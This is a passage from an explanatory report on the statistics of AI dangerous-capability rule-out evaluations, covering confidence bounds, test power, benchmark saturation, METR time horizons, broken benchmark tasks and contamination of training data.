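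Rule-out evaluations have the same weakness. A broken tool lowers the score, and running the faulty test on thousands of questions only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Researchers can check a drug trial's assay sensitivity by including a placebo group, which an effective drug should beat. For AI, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, suggests a similar check in which evaluators run the procedure on a reference model known to have the ability and measure how often the procedure elicits it. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate.

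Schumi and Wittes also describe "biocreep", in which drug B passes as not much worse than drug A, drug C passes as not much worse than drug B, and eventually a drug may pass that is no better than a placebo. Anthropic worried about something similar when comparing each model only with the one before it. A fixed cut score avoids this particular problem.

### Turning a score into an upper bound

In practice, an evaluator calculates an upper bound on the model's true score and checks that it is below the mark. The 95% upper bound is the true score at which a result as low as the observed one, or lower, would happen only 5% of the time. If a model answers k of n independent questions correctly, the exact bound is the value of p that solves

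Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions from n. The left side is the chance that a model with true score p gets k or fewer right. This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, which standard statistical software calculates.

If the model gets nothing right, the sum reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 5.8% for 0 of 50. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of questions, gives 6%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends an exact expression for small trials because it also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the bound for 0 of 50 is 8.8%.

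A model that solved none of 50 tasks could still have a true success rate of about 6%. This is very reassuring if the threshold is 50%. But if an attacker could try the model on thousands of targets, the threshold would have to be far lower, and 50 failures would not be enough to show that the model is below it. Kaur works through the equivalent problem for harmful outputs. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving none in a 520-prompt test. Bringing that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

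*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a check of an automated evaluator that found no false positives among 20 components. The upper bound on the false-positive rate was 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance fixed beforehand, so the evaluator passed. The paper sensibly rejects the stronger conclusion that the evaluator has no false positives.

If the cutoff is 50%, a model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly can be certified as below it, because the upper confidence bound on its true score is 48.7%. A model with a true score of 50% would get 40 or fewer right only 2.8% of the time. With two more correct answers, the upper bound would have been above 50%.

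The verdict also depends on the confidence level. The FDA typically allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly concluding that a drug works. At that level, the upper bound for a score of 40 out of 100 is 50.3%, which is too high to certify the model. Neither level is correct for AI. Kaur would set the required strength of evidence based on the prior odds that the model is safe and on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one.

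Developers can publish the bound as well as the verdict. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives the tightest limit that its data support, not only whether an effect fell within a chosen limit. Developers would still have to fix their cut score in advance, but readers could apply a stricter one to the published bound.

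Evaluators often simply add a multiple of the standard error to the score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The method fails most obviously when a model scores zero, because the standard error is then also zero and the formula implies complete certainty. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They prefer the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one, and consider the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary. For a certificate, the extra width at least errs towards false alarms, in which a model below the threshold is not certified.

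### Can the test clear a model that deserves it?

A strict test may protect against false clearance and still be useless because hardly any model can pass it. The power of a rule-out evaluation is the chance that it clears a model whose true score really is below the mark. With a mark of 50% and the 95% bound, the power is:

| Questions | True score 30% | True score 40% | True score 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
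| 20 | 42% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 | 99% | 62% | 24% |
| 500 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 72% |

A 100-question test is long enough for a model at 30% but would fail to clear a model at 45% about three times in four. An 80% chance of clearance requires about 150 questions for a model at 40% and about 620 for a model at 45%. Halving the distance to the threshold score roughly quadruples the number of questions required, so a benchmark long enough for one generation of models can be much too short for the next.

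Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example of detecting a 3-point difference between two models. Specialist tests are usually much smaller because good questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning skill with 75 tasks.

### Questions that come in groups

The binomial formula treats each question as a separate piece of evidence. Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, experiment or computer system, and a model that misunderstands one passage may get all of its questions wrong. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if results in a group are no more alike than results in different groups, and 1 if they are identical. The design effect then shows how far the question count overstates the evidence:

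design effect = 1 + (questions per group − 1) × intraclass correlation

Suppose the 100 questions above come in ten groups of ten, with an intraclass correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the test is equivalent to 100 ÷ 2.8, or about 36, independent questions. Kaur warns against putting such an effective sample size into the exact binomial formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials. A normal approximation gives an upper bound of 0.40 + 1.645 × √(0.24 ÷ 35.7), or about 53%, compared with 48% without the grouping. The model can therefore no longer be certified as below the threshold, even though its score is still 40%.

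The developer needs new scenarios to fix this, because writing more questions about the same ten won't be enough. At a correlation of 0.2, each scenario is worth at most five independent questions, however many the developer asks about it. Ten scenarios are therefore worth at most 50 independent questions, and a model scoring 40% needs about 65 to clear.

The correction can be much bigger on real benchmarks. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three of them, with and without an adjustment for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the adjustment tripled the standard error, as if the test had about one-ninth as many questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, it added only 10%, so an evaluator has to measure the effect on each benchmark.

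Even the adjusted figure may be too optimistic when there are only a few groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped tests, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals, so the 53% is best read as a rough figure.

### One attempt or many

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, software and settings ten times each on 500 real programming problems. The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results still varied with the "temperature" set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness.

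Average success is the chance that a single attempt works. Success within k attempts, or pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts works. If a model solved a task in c of m runs, the estimated pass@k for that task is 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k). For example, a model that succeeded in two of ten runs has an estimated 78% chance of at least one success in five attempts.

One of the agents in the study, DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of problems in a single attempt and 52.9% within five attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved about 88% within five. The gain was smaller because the agent solved some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever. It would fall below a 50% threshold if measured by average single-attempt success, but above it if measured by success within five attempts.

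In best-of-k, a person or program picks one of k answers and only that answer counts. If the picker always recognises a correct answer, best-of-k is the same as success within k attempts. If the picker chooses at random, best-of-k is no better than average success.

Which measure to use depends on the threat. Someone attacking their own copy of a program can safely check whether each attempt works, so success within k attempts is the right measure, with k set by a realistic budget. An intruder whose first mistake would alert the defenders may have only one chance, so average success fits better. A novice choosing among five laboratory protocols may not be able to tell which one is sound, so the evaluator should use best-of-k with a picker no better informed than the novice.

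Bjarnason and colleagues also report the rate of success on all k attempts, which was 15.5% for DeepSWE-preview at five attempts. This measure of reliability is usually a poor basis for a rule-out, since a model that causes harm half of the time would look almost harmless. The cut score must use the same measure as the model's score. If the human experts had one attempt at each question, their average is not a fair cut score for a model that had five.

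Repeated runs give a more precise estimate of average success, but they are not a substitute for adding tasks. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. With 50 questions and one run each, the standard error would be 7.1 percentage points. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to 4.1, because the error from sampling just 50 questions would remain. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), which examines up to 40 runs per task, also finds diminishing returns from additional runs.

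### The highest score of several snapshots

Developers may also test several versions of the same model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the highest score from any training snapshot. Some snapshots had no safeguards, and the company repeated the agentic tests (in which the model acts over many steps) on every snapshot.

Taking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates ability. Suppose five snapshots of a model each have a true score of 40% on a 100-question test. If their sampling errors were independent, the highest score would average about 46%. The exaggeration would be smaller in practice because the snapshots answer the same questions, which makes their errors partly correlated.

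Using the highest score across snapshots is conservative in a rule-out, though it would be misleading in an advertisement. Including more snapshots can only raise the highest score, so it can cause a false alarm but can't clear a model that would otherwise have failed. Using the highest score doesn't protect against a fault that affects every snapshot, such as a broken tool.

### New questions and new kinds of task

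An upper bound of 49% applies to more questions of the same kind. Kaur shows why it may not extend to real use, where a type of request that almost never appears in the test could make up most of what users ask. A model could respond harmfully to every such request and still get a clean test result. Unless the evaluator can justify an assumption linking the test to real use, the result puts no limit on the rate of harm in real use.

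Kaur compared two sets of adversarial prompts to 9,089 real user queries and found that the adversarial prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But most of the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the adversarial prompts represent real attacks.

One remedy is to state exactly which population the bound covers. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) developed a programming language in which an evaluator defines a set of situations and draws independent random prompts from it. They concluded with high confidence that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, responded safely at most 10% of the time in a set of driving scenes involving right turns in the rain. Because the set is explicitly defined, it is clear that the result does not cover other scenes, such as left turns in snow.

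Such a set is harder to define for dangerous capabilities. Experts write the questions they can think of and know how to grade. They cannot draw a random sample of all the ways to cause harm, because nobody has a complete list. A thousand more questions about known laboratory methods would narrow the interval for those methods, but would provide no statistical bound for a method the question writers had not considered.

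## Ceiling effects and saturation

Once a model gets nearly every question right, the more precise score from a longer test doesn't help determine whether it has the dangerous capability. Suppose a new model scores 97% on a 500-question rule-out evaluation with a cut score of 50%. The test can't rule out the capability, but the high score doesn't show that the model has it either.

When a model passes an easy test, the developer can no longer cite the test as evidence of safety, but the pass is only weak evidence that the model has the dangerous capability. If 99% of models with the capability pass and 90% of models without it do too, an evaluator who put the chance that the model has it at 20% before the test should raise that to about 22%.

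A ceiling effect is the loss of information near the top of a test. Raising the cut score doesn't solve this problem. If the three strongest models score 96%, 97% and 98%, a cut score of 97.5% would certify the first two as below the threshold, but their few wrong answers may come from slips or badly written questions rather than a lack of capability. The test also can't measure how much more capable a much stronger model is, since that model could score at most 100%.

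### Why scores stop rising

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and evaluators can no longer tell them apart. The ceiling is a true ceiling if the questions are sound and the models have learned to answer them. A noise ceiling is lower, because faulty questions stop even a perfect model from getting full marks. Scores can also stagnate, with the best models doing about equally well but remaining far below any ceiling.

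A noise ceiling can look just like stagnation on a chart of scores over time, but the two have opposite implications for ruling out a capability. If scores have stagnated at 30% on a sound test, the models are failing most of the tasks, which may be good evidence that they lack the skill. But if scores have levelled off at 70% because the other 30% of the tasks are broken, the models may have mastered everything the test can measure.

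Suppose a benchmark's grader rejects every correct solution on 30% of the tasks. A model that can solve 80% of the tasks would score 0.7 × 80%, or 56%, and a developer using a cut score of 60% would wrongly certify it as below the threshold. No model could score above 70%, so a developer using a cut score of 75% would certify even a model that can solve every task.

A cut score based on human experts partly corrects for faults in the test if the experts took the same test, because the faults lower their scores too. An absolute cut score, such as "half of the tasks", stays the same however many tasks are faulty.

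### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI has found serious faults in two widely used programming benchmarks, which ask a model to change existing software and use automated tests to check whether the change works. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the older of the two, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed and found flaws in 59.4% of them. The share across the whole benchmark would be lower, but some of the apparent plateau came from flaws in the tasks rather than limits in the models.

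OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes the audit. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running its tests and inspecting the models' attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers' review found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

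The true figure could be higher, since the detailed reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged. The faults fell into four main groups, which do not all push scores in the same direction:

| Fault | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the instructions never mentioned | Too low |
| Instructions leave out a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer | Too low |
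| Instructions point towards the wrong behaviour | Too low |
| Tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes | Too high |

The first three faults can cause false clearance, because a model gets no credit for competent work. The fourth, which can cause a false alarm, was the engineers' choice of main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents' choice in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks, the engineers' count leaves roughly a quarter of the benchmark with faults that mostly make scores too low.

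Hyrax (2026), a software company, described the result as a noise ceiling of about 70%. This isn't a hard limit, because a model can sometimes pass a broken task. The best model had already scored 80.3%, so even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. It could have done so with incomplete solutions, by guessing a hidden requirement, or because it had seen or looked up the answer. We therefore can't tell from the score alone how much of the remaining gap is due to the model.

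OpenAI uses evaluations to inform safety and deployment decisions, and it warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case. An evaluator should read the failed attempts and look for correct work marked wrong before treating a low score as reassuring. Removing broken tasks helps, but the upper bound must then come from fewer tasks.

### How common saturation is

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation across 60 text-only benchmarks. They drew candidates from 61 reports by major AI developers and from widely cited papers, and kept those with clear scoring and recent results for several models. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties.

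Their saturation index compares the gap between the best model and the fifth best with the gap that chance could produce. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, as fractions, the calculation is:

standard error of the gap = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] ÷ effective sample size)

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ standard error of the gap

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five models have identical scores, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

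The effective sample size is a choice. The ordinary formula would use the number of questions, but the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would then have almost no error. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number instead. The choice can completely change the verdict on a single benchmark. Suppose a test has 400 questions, and the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 86%:

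| Effective sample size | Standard error of the gap | Saturation index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (size ignored) | 45.9 points | 0.99 | Very high |
| 20 (square root, the default) | 10.3 points | 0.86 | High |
| 400 (every question counted) | 2.3 points | 0.05 | Low |

With the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated. Only 23.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category (out of five) when Akhtar and colleagues ignored test size, and only 18.3% did when they counted every question. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about whether "nearly half" are highly saturated.

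Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a model that included all the properties. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but age alone was not a statistically significant predictor. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. A larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index for the same gap.

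Several popular remedies for saturation made no clear difference. For example, benchmarks that asked for free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. However, benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of a similar age.

Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between public benchmarks and those with private test questions, and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. But they compared 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones. If half of public benchmarks saturated but only a quarter of private ones did, a sample of four private benchmarks would still include at least two saturated ones about 26% of the time, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit from secrecy. It is safer to conclude that private questions can prevent leaks but don't guarantee that a benchmark will avoid saturation,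 because models can still get better at the skill it tests.

Whether a benchmark can still support a rule-out depends on the distance between the model's score and the cut score, which the index doesn't directly show. The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five models clustered at 10% would get a high index even though the models fail nearly everything. If the test were sound, it could still help to clear them. A very large benchmark might separate models scoring from 85% to 95%, but it could clear none of them if the cut score were 50%.

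### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI agents on a scale that has no fixed maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a model should succeed half of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes an expert two hours in much less time. Most of the tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity.

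METR runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. The horizon can in principle be any length, but METR can only estimate it well if the suite includes both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't.

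In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

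After correcting a modelling mistake in March, METR (2026) estimated Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and described the confidence intervals as very wide. The newsletter Understanding AI cited an interval of 5 to 66 hours from METR's website, while Lawrence Chan of METR gave the upper limit as 60 hours.

Suppose the threshold were a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a person 40 hours. The estimate of 12 hours is well below that, but its upper limit is well above it. A developer would clear Opus 4.6 if it relied on the estimate, but not if it had to prove the model was below the threshold.

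The upper limit is so high because Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than 80% of the tasks, and no task was longer than 30 hours. On METR's fitted curve, the model's chance of success falls to 80% at a little over an hour but would still be above one in three at 30 hours. The suite therefore has no tasks long enough for the model to fail reliably, and the shape of the curve beyond 30 hours is mostly an assumption.

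This can produce strange results. METR tried counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. That could only improve the model's record, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, and without them it dropped more steeply at the long end. METR also found that other reasonable choices mattered:

| How METR analysed Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
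|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Rough correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

These changes all lower the estimate, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. Other changes raise it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts increased models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling rate of horizons hardly changed in any version of that analysis. The overall trend is therefore much more certain than any one model's position on it, which is what a certificate depends on.

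Even a precise horizon would need careful interpretation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller step than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. In follow-up research, METR (2026) found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight.

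In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, The Decoder reported, so METR stopped giving precise estimates in that range. METR said the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. That would make it useful for detecting a large jump in capability, but not for certifying that a model like Mythos Preview is below, say, a 40-hour threshold.

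METR published results from a newer suite in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of their designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are still well below the ceiling on such tasks, but the results depend on human judgement because a computer can't simply check the answers.

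### The rising cost of harder tests

In early 2026, Chan argued in a personal capacity, not for METR, that replacing saturated tests with harder ones would become steadily less practical. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, cost around $100,000 to make, which shocked many academics in 2024. If 50 new tasks each took a specialist 32 hours, having just two people complete each one would take 3,200 hours of work. Chan estimated that this could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of inventing the tasks.

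Extra funding can only partly shorten the time it takes to build a benchmark. A 32-hour task takes days to test on a person, and its designers may then have to fix it and test it again. Models keep improving in the meantime, so a benchmark may be saturated before it is finished. Chan predicted that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark made in 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models.

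Some critics thought METR could solve the problem by paying for more long tasks. METR's staff replied that money was only part of the difficulty. Their earlier sets of human timings had taken several researcher-years and were still incomplete. Most real work that lasts more than 16 hours also depends on other people or on background knowledge, so it is hard to turn into a self-contained test. METR had worked with Epoch AI, a research group, on a set of very long programming tasks called MirrorCode. Models partly saturated MirrorCode while it was still being developed, and its tasks were less representative than those METR already had.

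Others suggested avoiding a fixed maximum by giving models problems that nobody has solved, or simulated businesses in which a higher score is always possible. But an unsolved problem is a clean test only until someone publishes the solution, and it may be so difficult that even a dangerous model would fail it. With a simulated business, somebody still has to decide which score is low enough to be safe.

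Chan's prediction is probably too broad if it covers every kind of danger. In mid-2027, models may still be poor at some skill that a particular harm requires, and a sound test of that skill could rule out the harm. The argument about cost is stronger, because a developer needs a suitable test before deciding whether to release a model, and one that arrives a year later is of little use.

Chan also made the same point as Clymer and colleagues, that no accurate test can rule out abilities that a model really has.

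### How quickly a failed test goes out of date

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems, shows how quickly low scores can rise. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98%. The model also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

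Tier 4 scores show that a wide margin may not last, although Tier 4 doesn't test a dangerous capability. A developer with a cut score of 50% would have had a margin of 45 points in July 2025. Fourteen months later, the best model scored almost 48 points above the cut score.

The change can be even more abrupt when a task must be completed in full. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, runs cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Its hardest range was a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on this range. The two newer models succeeded without help in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

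The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the results don't show that the models could break into any real company. But a developer who had used GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to predict the next generation's abilities would have been badly wrong. Because the range was so difficult, the successes were also evidence of danger. The institute said the successes supported OpenAI's decision to rate both new models "Critical" for cyber risk.

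## Test questions in the training data

A benchmark score can also rise because of contamination, which is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data or in what it can look up during the test. Inflated scores are a concern for a company that wants to show off its model. In a rule-out evaluation, they are usually the safer mistake, because they make a harmless model look dangerous. But the steps developers take against contamination can push scores too low, and a dangerous model may then be wrongly cleared.

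### How answers reach a model

Sometimes the training data contains the test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) examines the data behind Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. One of the later training sets contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team reports scores on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the mistake.

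Training data can also contain a test question in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of a set of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. These are minimum figures, because the search covered only 1% of the first and largest stage of the training data.

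The solution to a test question is often published alongside it. SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs that programmers have already fixed in public, so the fixes, discussions and release notes are all online. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check of successful patches on SWE-bench, in which the bug report or its comments contained the solution in 32.67% of cases. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had used release notes from its training data on one task. The tests required a particular parameter that the instructions did not clearly specify, and the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

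A developer can also train on tasks that only resemble the benchmark. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half they had held back. Its score on a separate test of detective stories stayed flat. The model seems to have learned to do MuSR rather than to reason about mysteries, although its score on the detective test was close to chance, which could have hidden a small improvement.

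Finally, a model with web access can find the answer while it is taking the test.

### Looking for copies and memories

Developers usually delete training documents that share a long enough run of words or characters with a test question. This removes copies but misses most rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues tested several developers' published filters on the duplicates they had found. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and Anthropic's filter for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.78%. All the filters together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

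Benchmark authors can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every test file so that developers can search for it and delete any document that contains it. OpenAI recommends strict use of canary strings, and passwords on tests that people post online. But the string protects only the files that contain it, and someone who discusses a question on a forum is unlikely to include the string.

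Outsiders can't search most companies' training data, so they have to examine the model instead. A likelihood test measures the probability the model assigns to the exact wording of a question. An unusually high probability suggests that the text was in the training data. *Cross-Context Verification* points out that most commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. Later stages of training can also hide the signal.

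Another approach is to prompt the model to reproduce benchmark material. OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns per task trying to elicit details of SWE-bench Verified from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the official fix or the wording of the task in some cases, and Gemini once did so from little more than the task's ID number. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) describes a similar exercise with human judges, which found clear signs of memorization on more than 65% of the tasks for every model tested. On more than 18%, the model could reproduce parts of the fix or of the hidden tests.

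Evaluators can also compare a model's answers with the official ones. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, looked for a cluster of near-identical solutions and took the low similarity as a sign that models couldn't complete the tasks from memory alone. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes running the same task in separate sessions, assuming that a memorised answer will come out the same each time. Both checks are less reliable for short fixes, because there may be only one sensible way to write them.

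None of these methods measures how much the score depends on the leak. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) focuses on the difference between having seen a question and having benefited from it. A model may have seen a question without benefiting, either because it forgot the answer or because it could have solved the question anyway.

### Fresh questions and disguised ones

To measure how much a model benefits from seeing test questions in training, researchers can write a parallel test, a new set of questions as similar as possible to the old ones. The best-known early example is GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). It has 1,205 new problems, written by people to match GSM8k, a popular test of school arithmetic. When other people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.83%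 of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. Under a time limit, people solved about as many new problems as old ones.

Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new test, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the overfitted models could do arithmetic. For example, Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the old questions tended to drop further, but this explained only about a third of the variation in the drops, so a likelihood test would have been a poor way to estimate how far a model's accuracy would fall.

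A parallel test detects only an advantage specific to the old questions. In the MuSR experiment, the model improved equally on questions it had trained on and questions it hadn't, so anyone comparing the two would have found no gap and missed a 20-point increase.

Chen and colleagues disguised the old SWE-bench Verified tasks. They renamed files and functions throughout each project, reordered the code, rewrote parts of it and reworded the bug report. The software still behaved the same way and had the same bug.

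| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's drop is the largest partly because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the decline in scores. Rewording the bug report alone lowered the other three models' scores by 0 to 2 points, so an evaluator who only paraphrases the questions may wrongly conclude that memory does not affect the scores.

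The disguise might also have made the tasks harder, for instance by replacing helpful names with odd ones. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks dated after its release, and it solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise didn't make the tasks harder, but the test was small. A drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

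Evaluators can also test for memorisation by comparing a model's scores on items from before and after its training. GPT-5.4-mini scored almost 30 points lower on the new tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, but nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, so the gap is not an estimate of memorisation.

### How much a leak can raise a score

Researchers can measure the effect more directly by adding test questions to the training data themselves. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Up to 10 copies hardly changed the number of correct answers, but around 100 copies raised it sharply. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Their largest model had 344 million parameters,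 which is tiny by current standards. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so even 10 copies may raise a modern model's score.

Singh invented programming tasks with four possible answers, where the right one depended on a private fact that nobody could work out. He trained two versions of each model and gave each version the facts for a different half of the tasks. For every task, one version had seen the fact and the other hadn't, so differences in task difficulty couldn't explain differences in their scores. On tasks whose facts they hadn't seen, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Seeing each fact 64 times added only between 3.22 and 10.66 points.

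Singh's models kept almost all of this gain when the tasks were reworded, because they had learned which answer went with which task, and rewording didn't change the answers. The small models in the MATH experiment had instead memorised a string of text, which was useless once the wording changed.

Lighter exposure can also raise scores if the model learns the type of task. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items were semantic duplicates of benchmark questions. When artificial duplicates made up that share of the training data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on held-back MuSR questions.

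*BenchChecker* (2026) reports that excluding contaminated tasks lowered the success rates of the top ten leaderboard entries by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark with generally harder tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the drop was above 20% for tasks that take a person one to four hours, but below 10% for shorter ones. The effect varies too much, even within one benchmark, for an evaluator to apply a standard correction for leaks.

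### Answers found during the test

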